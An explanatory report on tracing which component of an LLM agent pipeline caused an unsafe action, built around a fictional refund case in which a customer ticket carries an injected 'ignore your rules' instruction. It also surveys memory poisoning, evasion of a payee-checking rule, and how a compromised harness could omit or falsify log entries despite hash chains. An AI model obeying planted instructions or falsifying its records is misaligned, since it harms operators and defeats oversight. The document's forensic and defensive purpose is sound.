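# Finding which component of an LLM agent pipeline caused an unsafe action from its logs

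## The investigator's question and an example case

A large language model (LLM) agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or paying out money, and ordinary programs carry them out. Companies use agents in customer support, software development and IT operations. An action is unsafe if it has an effect outside the system that the policy in force prohibited, such as paying a refund above the agent's limit or deleting a folder the agent was not allowed to modify. This definition applies whether or not an attacker was involved.

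After an unsafe action, an investigator has to find out what went wrong, usually with only the log, the stored events of the system's runs. Attribution means naming the step or part of the system that caused the action and giving the evidence for it. Research on attribution is young. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do and why; 24 of them date from 2026, and 17 are unrefereed preprints.

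### How an agent pipeline works

The model only reads and writes text. It receives a context (everything it can see at that moment, including its standing instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier steps) and returns more text, which may include a request to use a tool. The harness is the program that calls the model, runs the requested tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating this until the model's output contains no tool request. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses "harness" for all code that runs between model calls, including the code that shortens a long history and the code that reads and writes memory. In most systems the harness also writes the log.

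Much of the context comes from a memory store that supplies notes from earlier runs, a search that supplies documents, and other agents that send messages. Checks allow or block the model's proposed action before it runs. All of this together is the agent pipeline. A component is any separable part that somebody can change or replace: the model, a tool, a memory store, a retrieved text, a check, another agent, or the harness.

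A trace is the logged events of one run, in order. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay* (Jaineet Shah, not Kathrotia's co-author), writes a run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

where sₖ is the exact state from which the model makes its k-th decision, aₖ is the action it chooses, oₖ is the result that comes back, and y scores the outcome between 0 and 1. The model draws each action at random from a distribution that depends on the state, aₖ ~ π(· | sₖ), so the same context can lead to a different action on another day. It also means that the operator's rules, a customer's message and a two-month-old memory entry all reach the model in the same way, as text in sₖ.

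In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text where the agent will read it, and the model treats the text as an instruction. Shah and Kathrotia note that an agent built on a leading model followed planted instructions in about a quarter of the test cases in InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark.

### The refund case

The fictional case below is based on Shah's example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with an embedded instruction to ignore its rules and refund in full. The refund check and the amounts are not in Shah's example.

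Company policy forbids the agent to refund more than 50 euros. A refund check should enforce this, but someone has set its limit to 500 euros. A customer whose order cost 480 euros then sends in a ticket that contains the instruction.

| Event | What happened | Component that acted |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | The ticket text, with the injected instruction, enters the context | Harness |
| e2 | The model asks for the order details | Model |
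| e3 | The lookup result comes back | Order-lookup tool |
| e4 | The model plans a full refund | Model |
| e5 | The check allows the plan | Refund check |
| e6 | The model calls the refund tool for 480 euros | Model |
| e7 | The refund succeeds | Refund tool |
| e8 | The model sends the customer a confirmation email | Model |

The model made four decisions: e2, e4, e6 and e8. The unsafe action is the 480-euro refund, which the model called at e6 and the tool completed at e7.

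### What happened, what caused it, and who is answerable

A report on this incident would have to answer three questions. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) criticizes current practice for conflating them.

An investigator can reconstruct what happened from the log if it is accurate and complete. In this case, a ticket came in, the check approved a refund of 480 euros, and the refund was paid.

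Finding what caused the refund is harder, because it depends on what would have happened in runs that never took place. The investigator needs to know whether the refund would have gone out if the ticket had lacked that one sentence, and whether it would have gone out with the limit at 50. No one can answer the first question from a single trace.

The question of who is answerable concerns people and organisations: the customer who wrote the ticket, the employee who set the limit, the company that deployed the agent, and the firm that supplied the model. Sardianos and colleagues argue that each of the three questions has its own standard of evidence, and that courts and regulators need an answer to this one. HANSARD is a proposed architecture that has not been built yet, but the distinction between the questions does not depend on a working system.

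Finding the cause of an unsafe action doesn't settle who is responsible for it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) traces a harmful action through the developer, operator, user, agent and tools, and finds that none of them is obviously responsible. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) adds that causal contribution is not enough, because responsibility also depends on what a party knew or should reasonably have known. The employee who typed 500 instead of 50 and the customer who wrote the instruction may have contributed equally to the refund, but few people would judge them the same way.

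Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an action from what supported it, and point out that a false memory item can cause an action without supporting it. The customer's sentence gave the agent no valid ground for a refund, but it may still have caused the refund. An investigator who looks only for bad reasoning at e4 could miss it.

### From the refund call to the component behind it

The model decided to give a full refund at e4. By e6, when the agent called the refund tool, the context already held that plan and an approval from the check, so calling the tool was just the next step. Shah describes blaming e6, the natural first suspect, as a category error. Blaming e8, the polite email, would make even less sense, because the money had already gone.

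The investigator should look for what *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) calls the mistake step, the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. Other work calls this the decisive step. The same paper scores an attribution separately for the agent and the step. In the refund case, a single model made all four decisions, so an investigator who blamed e6 would get full marks for the agent and none for the step.

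In other settings too, the step that carries out an action may not be the step that decided on it. Shah and Kathrotia cite work on software patches that passed their functional tests but contained a vulnerability, in which the flaw rarely originated in the edit that introduced it. The origin can even be in an earlier run. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an attacker disguises a deletion command as a maintenance rule and the agent saves it to long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves the rule and deletes its own workspace. An investigator with only the later trace would see an agent acting on its own notes.

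Finding e4 still doesn't tell the company what to change. A step is an event in a run that is over, and nobody can edit it. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DAAF*, give the example of a retrieval step that runs correctly but returns stale knowledge, because a rule further upstream selected it. The step worked; the rule needs changing. For the refund, then, the investigator has to ask which component led the model to plan a full refund and which one let the plan through. There are five candidates:

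- The ticket text (e1) carried the instruction. The company can't rewrite its customers' messages, though it can screen them.
- The model (e2, e4, e6, e8) followed a customer's text against its own rules. A different model might not have, and neither might the same model on another draw.
- The refund check (e5) had the wrong limit. At 50 euros it would have refused a refund of 480.
- The refund tool (e7) did what the call specified. One could still ask why it has no limit of its own.
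- The harness built a context in which a customer's sentence stood alongside the company's rules. A harness can also lose rules on the way: in one test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the programs that condense a long history kept on average only 17% of the user's constraints.

The order-lookup tool is off the list because it returned the right order.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) states that explaining a tool's effect requires both the context that triggered it and the policy decision that permitted it. With only one of them, an investigator can't distinguish a failure to screen the input from a failure of authorisation. The refund case contains both failures, at e1 and e5, but the injected sentence is so conspicuous that an investigator could easily stop there and never check the limit. Reading the trace only identifies possible causes. Shah's method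 for testing them is to change one step, run the rest again and see whether the outcome changes. All of this assumes that the log is accurate, which is a strong assumption because the harness that wrote it is one of the five candidates.

### What a wrong answer costs

If the company blames the model and only retrains it to resist this kind of ticket, the limit will still be 500 euros, and the same check will apply to the next injected instruction the model follows. If the company only corrects the limit, the injection will still work for every refund up to 50 euros.

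Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) describe a worse version of the mistake in *The Misattribution Gap*. Three agents share a document store and write financial reports for a company's board. Somebody uploads a document that reads like a compliance policy, and from then on the reports contain customer identifiers that the real policy forbids. The company blames the model and retrains it. The violation stops but returns one reporting cycle later. The company then retrains the model again, still without removing the document that caused the violation.

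Ahad and colleagues tested whether existing tools would make this error by running three attribution methods on 64 cases in which they knew a poisoned memory entry had caused the harm. The methods came from Who&When, a benchmark for finding the responsible agent and step in the logs of multi-agent systems. One method blamed the model in all 64 cases. Another blamed memory in 32 and the model in the other 32. The third returned "memory_ambiguous" every time.

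The paper's abstract presents the result as 64 out of 64, but only one of the three methods achieved it. Who&When's methods also normally name an agent and a step, which is a different task from choosing between "memory" and "model". The experiments ran mainly on one agent framework, with open models of about 20 billion parameters or fewer. The retraining cycle is a hypothetical scenario. According to the discussion section, field data documents 31 organisations caught in it, but the introduction describes what appear to be the same 31 as companies that were poisoning AI assistants' memory. The study still supports a narrower, useful conclusion. A log can contain a forbidden output, no alarm, and a document that looks legitimate, and a method that reads only the log may then blame the model, with nothing to correct it. Chen and colleagues, whose survey includes this study, recommend tracing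 an unsafe action back to any earlier memory update before blaming the model or choosing a repair.

*StateWise* (2026) provides evidence from a controlled comparison that corrupted memory alone can induce unsafe actions. It reports 150 cases run with a correct memory record, with a corrupted one and with the record removed, while everything else was held fixed. The obvious repair is to find and remove the bad entry rather than retrain the model. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a way to rank stored memories for removal after harm has occurred, which substantially reduced the success of attacks in its tests.

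Removal can cause its own problems, though. In the *StateWise* comparison, deleting the record reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed for the task. *MemSecBench* (2026) found that 86.3% of poisoned cases passed a first check on the repair and only 62.5% passed a second. Damage to harmless memories was the larger source of failure. A company that purges its memory store after a wrong diagnosis would risk this damage without fixing the cause of the unsafe action.

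Yuan and colleagues measured how often different methods chose the right component to replace, though for failed tasks rather than unsafe actions. They ran a customer-service agent on 114 telecom support tasks, and it failed 83. Each of five components, including the support manual, the policy text and a setting for parallel tool calls, had a replacement ready. A language model given the full trace chose a component whose replacement counted as a valid repair in 41% of the failures, compared with 37% for random choice. With the language model's chosen replacements, the agent completed 36% of the tasks it had failed, compared with 12% when the unchanged system was run again. A predictor that the team trained on 5,280 controlled runs chose a valid repair in 81% of the failures, and its choices led the agent to complete 63% of the failed tasks.

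After the language model's changes, 19% of the 31 tasks that had originally succeeded now failed, against 3% with the predictor. The main results don't give this figure for the unchanged system, but its overall success rate of 28.66% on rerunning all 114 tasks implies that roughly 27% of the originally successful ones fail when nobody changes anything. So the 19% may just be chance variation between runs. The experiment is decent evidence that picking the wrong component wastes the chance of a repair, but poor evidence that it breaks tasks that had succeeded.

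## What has to be recorded before an incident

An investigator can't add a field to the log after the refund has gone out. If the harness never stored the limit that the refund check applied at e5, and somebody has since corrected that limit from 500 euros to 50, the configuration will show a check that should have refused the refund, with no record of why it didn't. Sardianos and colleagues propose that whoever deploys an agent publish a sealed "readiness profile" before the agent starts work. The profile lists the channels the system records, the known channels it doesn't record, and how long it keeps the data. A court could then distinguish evidence that the company never planned to collect from evidence that has gone missing.

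### The fields and the questions they answer

Every event needs its own identifier and the identifier of the event that triggered it, called its parent. With these, an investigator can work out which event triggered which, even when several agents write to the same log at once.

A call identifier joins a tool request to its result. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, show why this link matters. They tested a rule that flags a bank transfer if the payee has never appeared in the account data. They then added one line, which looked like a directory entry for the attacker, to each flagged run, and the rule accepted 94% of the 403 transfers. When they changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name came back in answer to a lookup the agent had made, the added line no longer worked in any run, and the rule caught as many attacks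 as before. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat the new rule.

The log also needs to include the full arguments of each call. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs that make the same three calls, which read the inbox, fetch past transactions and send money. In one run the money goes to a known supplier, and in the other to an account number that appears only in an email. A log of tool names alone would be identical for both runs.

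The exact context is harder to keep. To judge the model's decision at e4, the investigator needs to know whether the whole ticket reached the model, what text surrounded it, and whether the company's refund rules were included. Even the full text may not be enough. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which the server running the model kept internal state from steps that the harness had rolled back. This state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the request. They recommend logging an identifier for the state, or a note that the provider hides it.

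The log should record which memory entries the agent read, which it wrote, and which text each new entry came from. Otherwise an investigator can't tell whether the cause of an unsafe action lies in an earlier run.

The log entry for a check's decision needs more than the word "allowed". *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) lists the requested action, the verdict, the rule applied, and the person or organisation under whose authority the decision was made. The entry also needs the version of the policy in force at the time.

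Each approval needs an identifier and a count of how often the agent has used it, because an agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash can use one approval several times. When one agent delegates a task to another, the log should record the task, the data and permissions the first agent passed on, and what the second agent returned.

Logs need timestamps to show whether an approval was still valid, because the order of events doesn't show how much time passed between them. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a test log under a rule that consent lasts 24 hours. The same data export was allowed 12 hours after consent but was a violation after 48 hours.

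Shah and Kathrotia measured how losing some of these fields affects fault-finding. They planted faults in 120 runs and traced each fault backwards through the log. With their full record, they found the exact faulty step in 98.3% of runs. This fell to 48.3% without the links showing which text fed which, and to 16.7% with a log of tool calls alone. They chose the faults from the kinds of failure their record was designed to capture, so these figures don't predict success on real incidents, but they are good evidence that logging tool calls alone is not enough.

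### What replay needs

To rerun a decision, an investigator needs details that a plain account of events could omit. Sardianos and colleagues call the set of these details a determinism capsule. It contains the model version, the sampling settings, the seed (the number that starts the random draw) and every tool response. The replay can use the recorded responses instead of calling the real tools, so it doesn't send the 480-euro payment again.

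Solozobov's longer list of preconditions adds the full input, including tool descriptions and memory, the data any monitoring system received, the permissions and policy in force, and enough detail to recreate the environment. Investigators need the policy because they can't test a different limit without knowing the original one.

A company that rents its model may be unable to fill the capsule, because the provider can change the model without changing its name. Sardianos and colleagues conclude that an investigator may then have to withhold any claim about causes.

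For the refund case, the minimum record would look like this:

| Event | What the log must hold | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every event | Event, parent and run identifiers; time; which program wrote the entry | What happened in what order, and what triggered it? |
| e1 | Full ticket text, labelled as a customer's | Where did the instruction come from? |
| e2, e4, e6, e8 | Exact context, full output, model version, sampling settings, seed | What did the model have in front of it, and can someone rerun the decision? |
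| e3 | Identifier of the call at e2, full result | Did the model have the right order data? |
| e5 | Amount (480), limit applied (500), policy version, verdict, who set the limit | Did the check malfunction, or did it apply a wrong limit? |
| e6, e7 | Shared call identifier, order, payee, amount, result | What did the agent pay, and to whom? |
| Whole run | Memory reads and writes, approvals, delegated tasks, or an explicit "none" | Did an earlier run, a person or another agent contribute? |

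The explicit "none" matters because a blank could mean either that no one approved the refund or that the harness doesn't record approvals.

### What existing recordings lack

Shah and Kathrotia write that agent logs rarely include approvals and never include timestamps, citing a study by Kekatos and colleagues. That study examined recordings published with three safety benchmarks (sets of test tasks), not companies' production logs. Explicit approvals appeared in none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of 483 from STAC and 2 of 571 from R-Judge. None of the three benchmarks had real timestamps.

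The team fed the recordings to a temporal-logic monitor, a program that checks rules about the order and timing of events. One rule was

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

which means that whenever the agent takes a destructive action a, an approval for a must have come earlier. Without approvals in the record, the rule flags every destructive action, and a list of forbidden words would do the same job. The full set of five rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs.

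Better logging wouldn't have filled all these gaps. An AgentDojo run contains only one user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. In STAC the user does speak again, but only three of the 483 runs contained an approval before the harmful step. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, has a policy that requires the agent to ask before it changes anything, and 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained the user's permission before the change. So the shortage of approvals reflects how people built the attack benchmarks, and is weak evidence of what a company's own logs contain.

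Kekatos and colleagues propose recording at least twelve fields per event, including an approval identifier, the state before and after, and a label for how far to trust the source. These fields are enough for checking policies, but an investigator looking for causes would also need the model's context, version and sampling settings, which the list omits.

Logging tools also have gaps. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging methods commonly keep inputs, outputs and running costs, but fewer keep the permissions behind an action or the agent's stated reasoning.

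Solozobov proposes measuring such gaps by scoring each property of a decision as the fraction of its required pieces of evidence that are in the log. Suppose the harness logged only "refund 480 euros" and "allowed" at e5. Those are two of the four pieces Solozobov requires for a permission, so the permission scores 0.5. If the log holds everything about the payment, the payment scores 1. A claim that the check applied its policy correctly needs evidence of both, and it gets the lower score, 0.5. Averaging the two would give 0.75 and make the missing limit look less serious.

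The published software doesn't yet use this minimum. It scores twelve fields and combines the scores in a way closer to an average. Four sample inputs scored between 0.458 and 0.833, and every trace it scored failed the preconditions for replay. The score measures only whether evidence is present, not whether it is true, and this is a small demonstration by a single author.

### What one real agent leaves on disk

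OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis*, installed it on a virtual Linux computer, had it carry out a series of actions, and compared disk images from before and after each one. The main files they found were these:

| File | Contents | What happens to it |
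|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts (`<sessionId>.jsonl`) | Messages, tool calls, results, any reasoning the provider returned | Deleting a session only renames the file |
| `sessions.json` | Index of sessions, links from sub-agents to parents | Deleting a session removes its entry |
| `subagents/runs.json` | Which sub-agent ran for which task, and when | Entries go at once or, by default, after 60 minutes |
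| `workspace/memory/*.md` | Daily memory notes | The user can edit them by hand |
| `openclaw.json` | Model, channels, permissions | Backups keep some older versions |
| `/tmp/openclaw/*.log` | Runtime events with run and call identifiers | OpenClaw deletes files older than 24 hours |

Each line of a transcript has its own identifier and its parent's. A tool call also has a call identifier, and its result includes the same identifier, the output, an error flag and a time. The runtime log uses the same call identifier, so an investigator can compare the two files, but has to do so early because OpenClaw clears old runtime logs whenever the logger starts or its settings change.

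When OpenClaw starts a sub-agent, the parent's transcript records the task and the new session's identifier, and the index may name the parent. The sub-agent's own transcript records the parent's instruction under the role "user", so someone who opened only that file could easily conclude that a person had given it.

OpenClaw doesn't store the assembled context. One structure in the index can list the files that went into the context, but the list may be missing or describe only the latest state. An investigator can recover earlier versions of a memory file from the agent's read and write calls, but not changes the user made directly. A refund agent built on OpenClaw would therefore leave good evidence of the payment at e6 and e7, but only enough to approximate the model's context at e4.

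Gruber and Hilgert studied one version of the software on one operating system and looked only at data on disk. The software was developing quickly, so its file names and deletion rules may well have changed since.

### Compaction

A model can only take in a limited amount of text, so when a run grows too long, the harness replaces older turns with a summary or a placeholder. This is called compaction, and it can mislead an investigator who has the complete transcript.

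Suppose a supervisor writes "no refunds on this account" early in a long conversation. The harness later summarises the conversation and leaves that sentence out, and the agent issues a refund. The transcript still contains the instruction, so the model seems to have ignored it, but the instruction was no longer in its context. If the harness instead overwrites the original history, nobody can show that the supervisor ever gave the instruction.

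The log has to keep the original text, the summary that replaced it, and the point where the replacement happened. OpenClaw's transcripts mark that point. Shah and Kathrotia would also record which identifiers and user constraints survived each compaction. A program can check identifiers by matching text, but a summary may reword a constraint, so checking constraints needs another model call. The log should keep that call's prompt and output too. In Shah and Kathrotia's planted-fault test, removing the comparison of text before and after rewriting lowered the share of correctly located steps from 98.3% to 83.3%.

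Replacing old tool outputs with placeholders may be safer than summarising them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a comparison on software tasks in which agents solved about as many tasks with placeholders as with summaries, at lower cost. A placeholder also shows the investigator what the model could no longer see.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions cover

Many companies won't design their own log format, but they can use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. It is built around spans, which are timed records of single operations, each linked to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define common field names for model calls, tool calls and agents.

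OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI were still in "Development" status in May 2026, according to Greptime (2026). Recent versions added details of tool calls and a span for retrieving documents. But *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says existing logging tools should keep producing the older format, version 1.36 or earlier, unless the operator opts in to the new one, so a company could adopt OpenTelemetry and still lack the newer fields.

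The OpenTelemetry standard covers the basic structure well, with timestamps, parent links and call identifiers. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommend recording the name of the model that answered and an identifier for its response, but recording the messages sent to the model is opt-in. The evidence an investigator most needs about e4 may therefore be missing because nobody turned on message recording.

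Other fields have no standard place. Shah and Kathrotia's examples are the trust level of a source, what compaction dropped, where a merged memory came from, and how often the agent used an approval. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, a company newsletter, points out that the agent fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it or under what constraints. In the refund case, the 500-euro limit is one of those constraints. The company can add such fields to its spans, but it has to do so before the incident.

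### Storage, personal data and retention

The basic fields take too little storage to justify leaving them out. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes, and most types took 12 to 22 microseconds to write. At that size, a run with a thousand records would need about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would need about half a terabyte. These figures exclude the full texts, which sit in a separate store. A harness that copied the whole context at every model call would save the refund ticket four times, so it makes sense to store each text once and have the records point to it. Screenshots take much more space than the records, and a thousand of them can take hundreds of megabytes or more.

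Personal data is a more serious objection. The ticket may contain a customer's name, address and complaint, and the investigator needs its exact words. Version 1.27 of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* already required logging tools that capture prompts to let operators turn this off, and gave privacy as a reason. Shah and Kathrotia suggest logging fixed identifiers as keyed hashes, which are fingerprints computed with a secret key, and keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. An investigator can then match records without reading the customer's data, but still needs the ticket's text to see the injected instruction, because nobody can read it from a hash.

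How long to keep the text is therefore a trade-off. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for certain logs, which Sardianos and colleagues consider short compared with how long intruders go unnoticed and lawsuits last. They would keep the fingerprints for years and let the content expire sooner. If the company or the customer still has a copy of the ticket, an investigator can check it against the fingerprint to see whether it matches the original, but without a copy the investigator can prove only that some text existed.

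Conversations that feed the agent's memory need a longer retention period. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to keep any conversation that fed a memory entry for as long as the entry exists. If the company deletes conversations after 30 days, a poisoned entry from two months ago will still influence the agent, but the evidence of where it came from will be gone.

A retention policy only helps if the logs exist. Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue says her team has repeatedly asked companies for logs and heard three days later that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. She was discussing employees' unapproved use of AI in the Help Net Security interview *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*. A company can check for missing logs before an incident by picking an ordinary refund from last month and trying to fill in the table above from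 its own logs.

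## What a log proves when the suspect process wrote it

Suppose the refund company finds its logs, and they contain every field an investigator could want. The harness, which wrote them, is also a suspect. The investigator has to decide how much to trust the logs before using them to judge the model or the refund check.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

A log has integrity if nobody has changed it since the harness wrote it. It is complete if it contains every event it should, and true if every event in it happened as described. A log can have one of these properties without the others. If an employee edits the entry for e5 after the incident so that the limit reads 50 euros, the log loses its integrity. If the harness never writes an entry for e5, the log is incomplete. If the harness writes that a manager approved the refund when no manager did, the log is false. A test for later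 changes would not detect the omission or the fabrication, because nobody changed the log after the harness wrote it.

Most protections for agent logs detect only changes made after the harness wrote the log. They rely on a seal, which is a hash chain, checksum or signature. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) states this limit by listing completeness as an explicit non-goal, because its recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

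### How far an attacker can reach

The customer in the refund case could only send text, which can't edit a stored log but can affect what the harness writes. Shah and Kathrotia describe attackers who plant strings that look like source labels, so that the log records a false origin for a piece of text. The harness can counter this by attaching its own label whenever a tool returns data. An attacker could also flood the harness with events or steer the agent onto an unlogged channel, and Shah and Kathrotia consider both problems unsolved.

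An attacker whose code runs inside the harness process can do much more. The logger is usually in-process (it runs inside the program it reports on), so this attacker can drop or invent an entry before any seal covers it. An attacker who starts with only injected text may not find it hard to get code running. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw and three similar agents. Agents of this type can install third-party "skills", which may bring their own programs, and some can modify their own code. All four agents controlled file access at the same privilege level as they processed incoming text. An injected instruction that got such an agent to install a malicious skill could therefore place the attacker's code alongside the logger.

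An attacker with full control of the host machine can also read any key stored there and rewrite old entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume this attacker takes over at time t_c. Their system can protect what the recorder wrote before t_c, but it can't guarantee that anything written afterwards is true.

The operator, here the refund company, controls the host, the log store and usually the program that verifies the seal. It also has a motive to alter the log, since one of its own employees set the limit to 500 euros. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which describes a program that screens genome-editing plans, acknowledges that an adversary with administrative control could cut the program's audit log short, or rewrite it from any point and recompute the seal.

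### Hash chains, keys and trees

A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length, called a digest. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different digest, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. A hash chain uses this to tie each log entry to all the entries before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, ‖ means joining two texts end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The refund log has eight entries, so its chain ends in h_8. If the employee changes 500 to 50 in e_5, the stored h_5 no longer matches the entry, and anyone who recomputes the chain will see the mismatch. But H is public, so the employee can also recompute h_5 to h_8 in a fraction of a second, after which the chain verifies again. Only a copy of the old h_8, kept somewhere the employee can't reach, would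 reveal the change.

Removing the end of the log is even easier. Ali and colleagues point out that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log without e7 and e8 looks like the log of a shorter run. A verifier needs the latest digest and the number of entries from an independent source. An attacker might also delete the whole log or replace it with a new chain. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, therefore signs the latest digest at intervals or deposits it with a separate trusted service, which is known as anchoring. The interval determines how much recent history an attacker could remove without immediate detection. For high-risk systems, the paper suggests anchoring after every privileged action, which would mean after e7 in the refund case.

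A keyed chain makes recomputation harder by requiring a secret key k. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) defines one as

h_j = HMAC_k(j ‖ e_j ‖ h_{j−1})

where HMAC is a standard keyed hash. The security argument looks at the first entry where a forged log differs from the real one. The attacker needs a valid digest for that entry, and the key's owner never computed one, so the attacker would have to break HMAC itself. Cutting the log short is still possible unless the verifier has kept a checkpoint that includes the log's length.

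This argument only covers attackers who don't have k. If the harness computes its own digests, k is in its memory, where code inside the harness can use it. Ali and colleagues' software has the same problem, because the default key it uses to sign certificates is in the same process as the screening program. They say a real deployment needs a separate signing service and a verifier that cannot sign.

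Evolving keys protect earlier entries even if an attacker steals the current key. After each entry, the logger computes the next key from the current one, for example k_{i+1} = H(k_i), and erases the old key. A trusted party elsewhere keeps the first key and can derive the rest. An attacker who breaks in just before e6 finds k_6 but can't reverse the hash function to get k_5, so the trusted party could detect any change to e1 through e5. The attacker can still write anything from e6 onwards. *NovaFabric* (2026), which proposes sealed records for agent runs, credits Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey with applying evolving keys to logs on untrusted machines in 1999.

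A log can also be stored as a Merkle tree. The logger hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the digests in pairs until a single root digest remains. To prove that e5 belongs to the refund log, the company would show e5 and three digests: one for e6, one covering e7 and e8, and one covering e1 to e4. An outsider could then verify which limit the check applied without reading the customer's ticket. For a log of a million entries, the proof would need 20 digests. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach's 2009 history tree also provides short proofs that a later version of a log extends an earlier one without changing it.

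An operator could still maintain two trees and show different ones to different people. According to *NovaFabric*, Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, identified this risk but left the details of a defence to later work. *NovaFabric* has a group of independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it.

### The refund log without the injected sentence

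Suppose that someone has altered the harness, or that it has a bug that strips certain text from its log entries. It passes the customer's full ticket to the model, but it logs a version e1′ that lacks the injected instruction. The chain then starts from the false entry:

h_1 = H(h_0 ‖ e1′), h_2 = H(h_1 ‖ e2), …, h_8 = H(h_7 ‖ e8)

A verifier reads e1′ from the log, computes the same h_1, and ends at the same h_8, so every link is valid. Neither a secret key nor evolving keys would help, because the harness would use the real key on the false entry. Anchoring h_8 with an outside service would only prove that the false log existed by the time h_8 was anchored.

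The investigator would see an ordinary complaint, followed by a model breaking the company's rules unprompted. The ticket would no longer look like a possible cause, and the model would seem much more at fault than it was. If the harness also logs the exact context at e4, the missing sentence should appear there, and comparing e4 with e1 might expose a simple bug. But the harness writes both entries, so someone who deliberately altered it could remove the sentence from both. The customer's own copy would show what the ticket originally said, because the harness never controlled that copy.

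### What tampering tests measure

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder on a synthetic log of 10,000 events. They edited, deleted or reordered entries at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its end. They also tested forks, where two versions of the log share a beginning and then diverge, so that someone can show each to a different person. They repeated the tests while adding one layer of protection at a time.

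| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain's 90% means it detected changes at 9 of 10 positions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained that entry's digest. The Merkle tree detected those changes because the recorder built a tree for every 100 events, and a changed event no longer matched the digest in its tree. Detecting forks required an anchor outside the log, in this case on a public blockchain, because each branch was valid on its own.

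These percentages depend on what the simulated attacker did. A chain catches an edit only if the attacker leaves the later digests unchanged. Recomputing them would have created something like a fork, and the chain caught no forks. The result for the last entry may also be better than it would be in practice, because the 10,000 events divide evenly into batches of 100 and the last event therefore already belonged to a finished tree. In a live system, up to 99 of the newest events may not yet belong to one, and these could include all eight events of the refund run. The team ran each tampering test once, so the table is a check that the design works as intended rather than an estimate of how often it would catch real attackers.

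*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) tests a simpler design, which logs people's signed decisions about whether a halted agent may resume and protects the log with a keyed chain. Fernandez tampered with ten-entry logs in five ways, 100 times each: changing a field, deleting a middle entry, swapping the first two entries, replacing a digest with random characters, and forging one digest while updating the next entry to match. The verifier detected all 500 cases, but the outcome hardly varies between repetitions, so the experiment is closer to five tests than to 500. None of the five methods removed the last entry, and the attacker never had the key, which a compromised harness with an in-process logger does have.

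*CUSTOS* (2026) is more careful about what such tests can show. Its 1,000 tampering trials used a log anchored every 1,000 records, and it claims to detect changes only if they were made after anchoring and the signing key remains safe.

### Do existing harnesses keep a record that outsiders can check?

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem these tests leave out, where the harness itself logs something false or omits something. They ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks. Three harnesses were products for end users (aider, cline and opencode), and two were research tools (SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent). Eight tasks recreated failures from production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs. Another 140 runs used DeepSeek V4, and 84 used GPT-5.5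 on only three of the harnesses. During every run, a separate process outside the harness recorded what happened, so the researchers could tell when the harness's log was wrong.

An initial audit of the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including the five above, found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log that the software only adds to, one of them with a checksum that the software computed itself. The other thirteen had no such log. As for ordinary session records, 14 of the 16 frameworks either kept no lasting record or rewrote or deleted it in normal operation.

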